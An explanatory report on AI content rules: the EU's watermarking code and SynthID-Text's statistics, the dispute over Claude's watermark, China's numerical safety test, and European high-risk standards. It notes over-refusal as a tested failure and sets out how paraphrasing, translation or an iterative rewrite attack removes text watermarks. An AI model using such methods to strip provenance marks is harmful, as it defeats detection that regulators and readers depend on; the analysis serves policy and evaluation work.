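Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", a qualification that the right to erasure lacks. Feasibility depends partly on the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

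The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although an amending law gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. It does not cover standard editing that leaves the substance of a user's material unchanged, or systems that the law authorises for detecting and prosecuting crime. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

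Article 50 also requires deployers, the people and organisations that use such systems, to put visible labels on deepfakes and some published text. The marks required by Article 50(2) are meant to be read by software, and most people will never notice them.

### From first draft to final code

The European Commission's AI Office appointed six independent experts to work out what providers should do in practice. They wrote a code of practice over three rounds of consultation. The process involved more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments, according to the Commission's Q&A page on the code, also titled *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

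The first draft appeared on 17 December 2025. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) describes its approach to marking as "multilayered", but the draft did not specify the layers. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) covers the later changes. The second draft, in March 2026, made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for sound, images and video. A watermark is a hidden, machine-detectable pattern in generated content that indicates which system produced it. In the final version, a publicly readable watermark is only one of several options.

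The experts also dropped the first draft's requirement that providers use fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", and both techniques are now optional. With fingerprinting, the provider keeps a compact description of each output and later compares it with suspect content. With logging, it keeps a record of the output itself. Providers could use a log to identify passages too short for a watermark, but they would have to store what their users had generated.

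The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) came out on 10 June. It starts from the premise that no single marking technique yet meets all four of the law's requirements, so most content needs both digitally signed metadata attached to the file and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself.

Text copied from a chat window has no file to hold metadata, so the watermark alone is enough. A PDF or Word document can hold metadata, so it needs both metadata and a watermark. The Code exempts very short text and requires a watermark in free text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model produces. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that a watermark may be less reliable in text of about that length than in a very long text.

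The table shows how the Code interprets the law's four adjectives.

| Requirement | Meaning in the Code | What the provider has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can obtain a detection result and understand it | An assessment with users, without a numerical measure |
| Reliable | The detector distinguishes the system's output from other content | Low error rates on varied samples, without a stated maximum |
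| Robust | The marks survive ordinary processing and resist attacks | The same error rates after changes to the content, again without a maximum |
| Interoperable | Detection works across different companies' systems | A shared solution for watermark detectors by 2 February 2027 |

Providers test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones emerge. The Code has turned a vague duty into a specific list of things to build, but each provider still chooses its own acceptance threshold, subject to review by the authorities.

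The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July. Signing it does not bring a presumption of conformity, but it does make compliance easier. The Commission says that companies taking another route must demonstrate that their measures are adequate, and national authorities will assess these measures individually. The law firm Reed Smith says that authorities may also count adherence in a company's favour when they set a fine. By 18 November, the Commission had listed 266 signatories, 103 of them for the section on providers. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft.

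The European Commission has also written guidelines on what Article 50 covers. It approved their content on 20 July, but according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they apply only after formal adoption in every EU language. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the guidelines exclude source code, AI-generated translations, short outputs and messages between machines from the marking duty. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, gives captions and interface labels as examples of short outputs.

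Source code and short outputs are among the hardest kinds of text to watermark, so excluding them narrows the feasibility gap.

### Signed metadata

The usual standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera manufacturers use it to record where a photograph came from. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* describes the company's version as a small signed note saying that Claude may have made or processed the file. In outline, such a note works as follows:

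1. The provider's software writes the note and computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It signs the note and the hash with a private key that only the provider holds, and attaches the result to the file.
3. Anyone's software can then recompute the hash and use the provider's public certificate to check the signature.

If somebody changes the picture or the note, the signature check fails. A forger cannot produce a valid signature without the private key, so a valid one is strong evidence of the file's history.

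The metadata note is much easier to remove than to forge. A screenshot copies the picture without its metadata, and some programs discard metadata when they convert or save a file. A missing note therefore doesn't show whether a picture was AI-generated. The second layer is a watermark in the pixels, which may survive a screenshot.

IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out that fact-checkers now have to upload an image by hand to each AI company's system to check whether that company's AI generated it. The Code's rules on detectors would let outsiders automate these checks, even for images that have lost their metadata.

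*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) warns that editing a file can leave its metadata contradicting its watermark, and calls for a common specification for how software should detect this.

### A watermark made of word choices

A watermark can be hidden in text through the many small word choices a language model makes. After "The weather today was cold and", the model might continue with "grey" or "overcast", and it normally uses a random number to choose between them. The best-known text watermark, SynthID-Text, replaces that random number with one that depends on a secret key. Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in 2024 and uses it in Gemini.

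For each token, the process runs like this:

1. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is.
2. The software combines the secret key with the last few tokens, usually four, and uses the result to give every candidate a score that looks random, such as 0 or 1.
3. It draws several candidates according to the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score advances, and chance settles ties.
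4. The winner becomes the next token in the text.

A detector with the same key recomputes the scores for a finished text and averages them. About half the scores are 1 in ordinary text, but the share is higher in watermarked text because the watermarking process favoured high-scoring candidates. The reader sees nothing unusual, since the model might have chosen any of the candidate words without the watermark.

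The version of the watermark that companies report using does not change the probability that the model gives any particular response, averaged over all the values the key might produce. A stronger setting changes those probabilities but makes the watermark easier to detect.

The method has few usable alternatives when the next token is nearly certain. After "2 + 2 =", there is no harmless alternative to "4". Factual statements, quotations and computer code therefore carry a weaker mark than an essay or a story.

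Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that the company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region, so an EU rule has changed the text that Claude gives to users outside the EU, such as those in Brazil and Japan. Anthropic's current list of covered models, in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, also includes many released before August.

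Anthropic acknowledges several limits of its detector. A positive result means Claude was probably involved, but does not distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A negative result does not show that a person wrote the text, which may have come from another company's model or be too short to test. Light editing will probably leave some of the mark, while a complete rewrite will remove it. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens.

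This last problem is more serious with open-weight models, because anyone who runs one on their own computer controls how it picks tokens and can leave the watermark out.

### Why 200 tokens can be too few

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give formulas for a much simplified version of the real system, with a single tournament round between two candidates, each scoring 0 or 1. The formulas can be used to estimate roughly how much text a detector needs.

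The strength of the mark depends on how predictable the text is. Call the chance that two independent draws produce the same token *C*, the collision probability. When the candidates are the same, the watermark has no choice to make, and the token scores 1 half the time. When they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates scored 0, which happens a quarter of the time. So:

*average score = C × 1/2 + (1 − C) × 3/4 = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4*

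Suppose the model's next word is always one of two equally likely words, so that *C* is 0.5. The average score is then 0.625 in watermarked text, compared with an expected 0.5 in ordinary text, so the signal is 0.125.

Ordinary text will sometimes score above 0.5 by luck, and more often when it is short. To keep false alarms at or below a rate *α* in a text with *n* scored tokens, the detector can require a signal above

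*threshold = √( ln(1/α) / 2n )*

For a 1% false-alarm limit and 200 tokens, the threshold is about 0.107. The expected signal is only slightly higher, at 0.125, and scores vary by chance, so the detector would recognise about seven in ten unedited texts.

Now suppose someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random. Each score depends on five tokens, the scored one and the four before it, and a change to any of them turns the score into noise. The probability that all five are unchanged is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The signal therefore falls to 0.125 × 0.59, or about 0.074, and the detector now misses the watermark roughly five times in six. For a 50% chance of detection, the threshold would also have to fall to 0.074, which takes about 420 tokens.

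The threshold formula is cautious and works for any scores between 0 and 1. Delbianco and colleagues also use a normal approximation, which would lower the threshold at 200 tokens to about 0.082 and the length needed for even odds of detection to about 250 tokens. With either formula, a text at the Code's limit is more likely than not to escape detection after this much editing.

The text length needed to detect a watermark grows with the inverse square of the share of scores that survive editing. If 59% survive, the text needs to be nearly three times as long (1/0.59²), rather than 1.7 times (1/0.59), because the detector cannot separate the surviving scores from the ruined ones, which dilute the average. In one simulated case with 4,000 tokens, a provider who did not square the share would have claimed that its watermark tolerated the replacement of 36% of tokens, when the true limit was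 20%.

These calculations describe a simplified case. SynthID-Text usually runs several tournament rounds, which add to the signal. People also tend to rewrite occasional sentences instead of changing every tenth word, which leaves longer stretches of the mark intact. But much real text is more predictable than a constant choice between two equally good words, and that predictability weakens the signal.

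Tests of the real method also suggest that 200 tokens may be too few for reliable detection. Nemecek and colleagues ran Google's published software on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their detector recognised 39% of unedited watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. It used a simple average of the scores, and the more elaborate detector that Google also distributes might do better.

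The Code's threshold is therefore the text length at which a provider must start adding a watermark, but the watermark may not be detectable in a text of that length.

### The attack that no watermark survives

Longer texts and better detectors make watermarks easier to detect after ordinary editing, but *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2024) proved that a sufficiently well-equipped attacker can remove any watermark that preserves the text's quality.

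The attacker needs a way to judge whether a text is still a good answer and a way to make small random changes that often preserve its quality, but does not need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works. The attacker changes a phrase, keeps the change if the answer is still good, discards it otherwise, and repeats. After enough rounds, the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers. The watermark is then almost certainly gone, because few good answers can carry it. If many did, the detector would constantly flag good answers that people had written themselves.

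An attacker can use a second chatbot as a rough version of both tools. Whether it is good enough depends on the text. It is easy to check that a rewritten thank-you letter still reads well, but a rewritten legal argument might need an expert to confirm that it is still sound.

This proof implies that nobody could comply with Article 50(2) if it required marks that were impossible to remove. Delbianco and colleagues argue that the law avoids this problem because it requires robustness only as far as is feasible for the type of content, at reasonable cost. It can still require a mark to survive copying, cropping or the correction of a few words, and an authority can test whether the mark survives each of these. Much AI-generated text reaches readers without anyone trying to disguise it.

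The Code matches the research less closely than the law does. It lists paraphrasing and translation into another language and back among the "typical processing operations" that marks should withstand. Nemecek and colleagues summarise research which found that paraphrasing by a second model greatly weakens text watermarks and that translation removes them. A provider can rely on the Code's qualification, "to the extent technically feasible", but the requirement then has little force for those two operations, which a student or a propagandist would probably try first.

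Detectors that look for an AI-like style are no way round the problem. Sadasivan and colleagues derived a ceiling on how well any detector can separate human from machine text:

*AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2*

AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The distance *d* between the two kinds of text runs from 0, if they are statistically identical, to 1, if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.2, even the best possible detector could reach an AUROC of only 0.68. As models learn to write more like people, *d* shrinks. A watermark increases the distance for anyone who holds the key, but editing the text reduces it again.

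### The dispute over Claude's watermark

Thousands of people argued online about Anthropic's announcement. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and a tool advertised as able to remove the watermark received more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Nemecek and colleagues reduce the complaints to four claims: that the watermark makes Claude's output worse, that it secretly identifies users, that it is so easy to remove that it is useless, and that nobody can avoid it.

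Evidence on editing shows that a mark in text can survive a few changed words but disappear when the text is paraphrased. This supports neither the claim that marks are trivially removable nor the claim that they are inescapable, and the two claims cannot both be true.

To test the complaint about quality, Nemecek and colleagues gave each of their two models 500 open-ended questions. For each question, they generated one answer with the watermark and two without. One of the unwatermarked answers had the same random starting point as the watermarked one. The other had a different starting point, which showed how much a model's answers vary even without a watermark.

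The watermark affected prose no more than changing the starting point did. Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for another language model to predict, fell by 0.3% on both models. An AI judge compared the answers without being told which were watermarked. It rated most pairs as ties, and watermarked answers won about half the time overall.

Users had worried most about the watermark's effect on code. On 364 programming problems, 61.8% of Gemma's programs passed their tests with the watermark and 61.4% without it, a difference well within chance. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with the watermark, more than chance would easily explain, so the watermark may slightly harm some models' code.

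The detector did barely better than chance on the same programs, with an AUROC of 0.55 on one model and 0.57 on the other, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 on prose. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that for code, the detectability required of providers is a bigger problem than the quality users receive. They assume that the legal duty covers code, but the Commission's guidelines exclude it.

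Anthropic had given much the same answer about quality, citing its own tests and a Google trial in which users rated watermarked and ordinary Gemini answers equally well. The trial covered nearly 20 million responses, but Google ran it and published only the totals. The independent tests used small open-weight models, English prompts and an AI judge. Together, the trial and these tests make it unlikely that the watermark seriously harms Claude's prose, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this because users cannot switch the watermark off and compare.

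The complaint about surveillance is harder to settle. SynthID-Text, as published, adds no information about the user to the text, and Anthropic says that its watermark cannot be traced to a person, organisation or chat. But a company that gave each customer a different key could identify the source of a text by checking which key matched. There is no sign that Anthropic does this, but it would not be visible from outside, and only an auditor with access to the keys could rule it out.

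Outsiders could check one assurance, that the watermark adds no hidden characters to the text, and it held up.

Another objection came from people who use Claude to tidy their own writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who do this could add an AI watermark to a press release that a person drafted. Anthropic replied that the watermark attaches only to words that Claude chooses, so a proofread text contains very little of it. This is convincing when Claude corrects a few commas, but it does not help someone who writes in Polish and has Claude translate the text, since Claude then chooses every word. Anthropic marks translations even though the guidelines, as Reed Smith describes them, do not require it.

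AI companies have also had doubts about text watermarks. Google acknowledged in a 2024 paper that paraphrase and translation weaken its watermark. OpenAI said that year that it had built a text watermark but not released it, because it considered the mark too easy to get round and feared that even a low error rate would produce many false accusations if the tool were widely used. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector could wrongly flag 10,000 of a million human-written essays. OpenAI also worried about the effect on people writing in a second language, who rely more on AI for help.

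A provider can reduce false accusations by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more marked text. The concern that detectors will wrongly flag people writing in a second language comes partly from style detectors, which flag simple, predictable writing. A watermark detector checks for a key and ignores style, so it should not mistake these writers' own prose for Claude's. It would still flag people who use Claude to make their writing more fluent, and a teacher who treated that result as proof of cheating would be treating them unfairly.

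Nemecek and colleagues consider the lack of independent checks a worse problem than any flaw in the watermark itself. They ask companies to publish matched outputs with and without the watermark, provide detectors that report a score instead of a yes or no, and disclose their settings, including whether they switch the watermark off for highly predictable text. A company could do all of this alone, but their other proposals need institutions that do not yet exist, such as accredited auditors for the keys and an agreed test protocol. They also call for a common way to query different companies' detectors, but overlook that the Code already requires one by February 2027.

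### A certificate with room for doubt

Delbianco and colleagues propose a certificate that states how well a watermark performs under specified conditions, and a signed report for each text checked. A yes or no is a poor way to report evidence that may be weak, so the report gives one of three verdicts: watermark supported, watermark not supported, or inconclusive.

To reach a verdict, the provider first collects texts that it knows to be marked or unmarked and that resemble the one in question in language, length and amount of editing. It then compares the new text's score with both groups:

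- If hardly any unmarked texts score as high, "unmarked" is ruled out.
- If hardly any marked texts score as low, "marked" is ruled out.
- If exactly one possibility remains, that is the verdict. If both remain, or neither does, the result is inconclusive.

The provider sets a separate maximum rate for each type of error. Delbianco and colleagues use 1% for wrongly attributing a watermark and 10% for wrongly excluding one, because a false accusation does more harm than a missed watermark.

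Suppose the provider has 999 marked and 999 unmarked texts. The method adds one to both the count and the total to account for the new text. If four unmarked texts score at least as high as the new one, the figure for "unmarked" is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. This is under the 1% limit, so "unmarked" is ruled out. If 300 marked texts score as low as the new one or lower, the figure for "marked" is about 30%, so "marked" remains possible and the verdict is that the evidence supports a watermark. If 50 unmarked texts had scored at least as high as the new one, neither possibility would be ruled out and the verdict would be "inconclusive".

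In simulations, the error rates were very close to the chosen limits. When the researchers replaced 10% of the tokens in marked texts, the method classed about two-thirds of the 200-token texts as inconclusive and only 24% as supported. At 3,200 tokens, it classed 90% as supported. As the evidence weakened, the method mostly returned inconclusive results rather than wrong ones.

The detector performs this well only when the texts it checks resemble those it was calibrated on. When the researchers calibrated it on unedited texts and then gave it texts with 15% of the tokens replaced, it wrongly ruled out a watermark in 80% to almost 100% of cases, instead of the intended 10%. This is a serious problem in practice, because someone who finds a suspicious text online usually doesn't know how much it has been edited. The report can flag a text that falls outside the certified conditions, but only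 if there is some way to tell that it does. The predictability of the text also matters. In two simulated groups of texts with the same length and amount of editing, 5% of results were inconclusive in one and 52% in the other, because the model had fewer real choices to make in the second.

The certificate would therefore have to name the model and detector versions, the languages, lengths and kinds of text covered, how predictable those texts are, and how much editing the tests allowed for. A new model or key would require recalibration. An authority could then repeat the tests and compare companies, which the Code's internal benchmarks do not allow. The certificate would have no official status under the AI Act. The evidence for its performance so far comes from simulated text with random replacements, so it would need a trial on real documents before any standard could be based on it.

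The Code requires providers to offer their detectors free of charge, but lets them restrict detectors for free text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, as long as the results remain unreliable. Anthropic's text detector is in a private preview for such organisations and some business customers, while anyone can use its checker for files. The restriction protects people from accusations by amateurs, but someone accused because of a watermark may be unable to run the test themselves.

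Under the Code, such restrictions must end once more reliable detectors become the state of the art. Delbianco and colleagues point out that this creates an awkward incentive, because the companies that build the detectors largely determine how reliable they become and have more freedom to decide who may use a detector if it is unreliable.

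## China's numerical safety standard for generative AI services

China's standard for generative AI services requires at least 90% of a sample of a model's answers to be free of the 31 risks it lists. The EU's code on marking AI content, by contrast, lets each provider choose its own acceptance threshold.

### From the interim measures to the test

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI. Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to cover most public chatbots.

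Such services must also go through one of two procedures. A company with its own model files the service with the national regulator, while a company whose app calls a model already on file registers with a local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from 20 November, gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by the end of October. Four months earlier the totals were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Most of the growth came from apps that rely on a model already on file. Each app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

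TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out the details of the assessment. It circulated a draft in October 2023 and published the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), in February 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes it as a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17. Companies could test themselves or hire an outside assessor, and they submitted the report when they filed. They could use a different safeguard from the one in the document if they proved that it was equally effective.

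The current national standard is GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which was published in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November that year. The "T" means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but its introduction says it supports filing, registration and testing, so a company that ignored it would presumably find filing harder.

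Most of the 2024 document survives, including all 31 risks and every pass rate. The main changes are these:

| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Providers must pay attention to deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons | No mention |
| Services built on another company's model | The model must be on file with the regulator | No such rule |
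| Chips and software | Providers must assess the security of supply | No such rule |
| Users who keep entering illegal content | Measures such as suspension after three times in a row or five in a day | The provider sets and announces its own limit |
| Backdoors hidden in a model | No mention | Regular checks |
| Models that run on phones and other devices | No mention | Content checks, safety logs and updates |

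The sample sizes and the limits on refusals also moved from the main text to an appendix marked "for reference", while the 90% pass rate remained a requirement. The deleted sentence on dangerous abilities never had an accompanying test, so removing it probably changed little in practice.

### The risks and the training data

The standard sorts its 31 risks into five groups and recommends a minimum number of test questions for each risk. The last column adds up these minimums.

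| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 140 |
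| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole bank must contain at least 2,000, so the provider chooses the topics of at least 870.

Checks begin with the training data. Before collecting from a source such as a website, the provider samples it, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mostly means content with a risk from the first four groups. After collection, the provider samples the source again, applies the same limit, and then filters all the data.

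Two final checks apply to each type of data, such as text or images. People examine at least 4,000 random items, of which 96% must be clean, and software scans at least 10% of the data, with 98% of that sample required to be clean. The threshold for software is probably stricter because keyword lists and classifiers miss some problems a person would notice.

The rule on personal data allows no failures. In a random sample of at least 4,000 training items, every item containing personal information must be covered by the person's consent or another legal basis. A company that trains on billions of web pages would probably struggle to show this. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition in Chinese AI.

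### How the answers are tested

The reference method for testing a model's answers has four steps:

1. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, covering every language and type of content that the service supports, and updates it at least once a month.
2. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people judge the model's answers. It also draws at least 1,000 for software to judge.
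3. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.
4. The provider builds two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model must refuse and one of questions it must not refuse. It draws at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

The questions that a model must not refuse cover 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. A chatbot therefore cannot pass by declining to discuss Chinese politics, and its answers must still avoid the risks in the first group.

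The 90% rate applies to the model's output before any filter alters or blocks it. Users of a finished service should see fewer bad answers than appear in the test, because providers must also screen what users type and many will filter the replies.

### What a 90% pass rate means

A random sample gives only an estimate of how a model would do on all the questions of the same kind. For a model whose true pass rate is 90%, the typical error with 1,000 questions is

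*standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095*

or just under one percentage point. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so a model that passes with exactly 900 acceptable answers could have a true rate anywhere from roughly 88% to 92%.

The standard compares the measured rate with 90% without allowing for this error. A model with a true rate of 89% would pass the human check about one time in six. The standard does not limit repeats, and a developer who ran the check on this model three times with fresh questions would have just over a 40% chance of at least one pass. A stricter rule could require about 916 acceptable answers, which would give roughly 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%.

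The error is small compared with what the threshold itself permits. If one answer in ten fails, the chance that someone who asks ten such questions gets at least one bad answer is

*1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65*

or 65%. This assumes that the failures are independent and that no filter intervenes. It also describes a person who asks the kind of question in the test bank, and most people rarely do. To bring the figure down to 5%, the model would need a pass rate of about 99.5%.

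The sample is already large enough to test for that. By the statistical rule that FAR.AI used for its failed jailbreaks, 600 acceptable answers in a row would give 95% confidence that the true pass rate is at least 99.5%. The regulator could therefore require a much higher pass rate without asking providers to test more questions, if models could meet it and the people judging the answers were consistent enough.

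An overall pass rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 about promoting terrorism. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and a model could fail all 25 and still pass with up to 75 other failures. Separate pass rates for the worst risks would prevent this, but measuring each rate precisely would require more questions than the present minimum of 50.

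### A clear target for a narrow idea of safety

Despite the number's flaws, a provider can use it to tell before filing whether its test result is good enough, which Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does not allow. TC260 took only about 18 months to go from the first draft to a national standard, perhaps partly because it mostly asked for keyword lists, classifiers and human reviewers, which Chinese internet companies already used to moderate content. Some of the companies that have to pass the test, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the Standardization Administration of China's version.

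Of the standard's features, the limit on wrong refusals would be the easiest for other countries to copy. Under this limit, a model that refused everything would fail the Chinese test. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard has no such limit.

The standard's list of risks is much harder to copy. It groups help for terrorists with harm to the national image, and a failure on either counts the same. In the introduction to its translation of TC260's 2024 document, CSET notes that some of the risks are widely recognised abroad, but that others, such as those involving China's political system and history, are specific to a tightly censored internet. A high score therefore partly measures how well a model follows the government's line, and readers cannot separate this from other kinds of safety using the overall rate alone.

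Companies' scores are also less comparable than the shared threshold suggests, because each provider can write its own questions. A company that scores 93% may have used easier questions than one that scores 91%. The standard's examples of good training practice include using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but the standard does not require the final test to use different questions. A model could learn to handle familiar questions and still fail when someone rewords them. Monthly updates help somewhat, but questions that the provider has never seen would help more. Authorities and outside assessors, for whom the standard is also meant as a reference, could write them.

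None of the 31 risks specifically concerns biological weapons or cyberattacks. Some requests for help with them would presumably count as promoting terrorism or as content that other laws prohibit, but a provider could meet the minimum for both of those risks without asking any questions about making a pathogen. The method is also used to assess only answers, so it would not show what an agent does with its tools.

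### What independent tests add

Tests by other organisations provide some of what is missing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The index grades companies on matters such as risk assessment and governance, so DeepSeek's grade does not measure how its models answer questions. The three failing grades do suggest that weak safety practice is not limited to China. FAR.AI's test in May, in which the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed almost completely, is more direct evidence about a Chinese model.

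Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs a platform that tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the platform launched with results for 15 developers worldwide, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the organisation found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The August update followed a new version of the platform, so some of the rise may come from a change in method.

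According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

These tests do not measure the 31 risks, so they cannot show that any of the models would fail the national standard. A model could do well on tests for political content and discrimination and still help an attacker break into a network.

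### Frameworks for more dangerous models

China has set out its thinking on such dangers mainly in documents without legal force. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 and the national computer emergency team publish under CAC's guidance, reached version 2.0 in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, stressed that the framework was not binding but could preview future technical standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly describes a regulator that exerts its influence through TC260 rather than rushing to issue new binding laws.

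Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) presents it as a response to AI agents. On the same day, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about. China Daily also mentions voluntary safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

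Researchers in China have also worked on thresholds for dangerous abilities. One scheme uses a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risks. A model below both lines can go into routine use, one past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one past the red line should not be developed or deployed further. The scheme is more like the safety frameworks of Western AI companies than like GB/T 45654. It addresses the right dangers, but no rule requires providers to follow it.

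### Compulsory standards for labels and agents

China does make some AI standards compulsory. The Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), numbered GB 45438-2025 without the "T", took effect on 1 September 2025 and specifies how providers must label AI-generated content. It covers visible labels for people and hidden ones for software, and its appendices give examples of visible labels in different kinds of content and on a chatbot's screen. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also calls for both kinds, but the EU left the practical details to a voluntary code, which gives watermarks a larger role.

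A second compulsory standard will cover AI agents. Yi (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, reports that China's standards authority formally began the project in July and calls it the world's first of its kind. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is leading the drafting with two other organisations. Yi explains that risk has spread from what AI systems write to what they do on their own, and lists information leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intent. The drafters want to turn broad safety limits into requirements that testers can check.

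Other work on agents is further along. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (Zhao, 2026) describes seven national standards published in June on how agents identify themselves, find one another, interact and call tools. The standards should make an agent's actions easier to trace. They also have a commercial purpose, because companies can reuse standard components and bring products to market sooner. TC260 is preparing more standards, and in May its working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting with more than 350 representatives, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

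The compulsory agent standard will apply to products for the public, so it would probably not cover an internal research model like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Its drafters cannot simply reuse the method from GB/T 45654. A reviewer can judge an answer by reading it, but reading an agent's output is often not enough to judge its actions. A 90% pass rate would also be unsuitable for an agent with access to a bank account.

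## The late European standards for high-risk AI

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, five months before China's TC260 circulated the first draft of its safety test. By October 2026, companies could rely on only one of the European standards, and the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk AI.

### What the Act asks of a high-risk system

Take a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Employment is one of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, and credit assessment is another, as the National Law Review notes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks for standards on what the program's provider has to do:

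- manage risks throughout the system's life;
- control the quality of the data behind it;
- build in logs of how it operates;
- give the employers who use it the information they need;
- make sure that people can oversee it;
- achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- run a quality management system, which includes monitoring the product after its release.

A tenth subject, after these nine, is how to carry out the conformity assessment.

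The high-risk rules apply when a company builds a generative model into a product for a purpose such as sorting applications. A chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could use it that way. The company is responsible for the whole product, including a model it did not train and probably cannot inspect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, therefore requires the company and the model's supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model.

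A customer who turns a ready-made AI system into a high-risk one also becomes its provider. The original provider must then share documentation, known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should make this change. A chatbot company could probably avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms of use, which would leave the customer to test the system from the outside. The standards being developed cover the finished high-risk system, but the Commission has not yet requested any for the general-purpose models inside it.

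### How JTC 21 makes a standard

The Commission first sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request, which they can decline. If they accept, JTC 21's working groups write a draft and put it out to public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national standards body. The committee revises the text, the national bodies vote on it, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.

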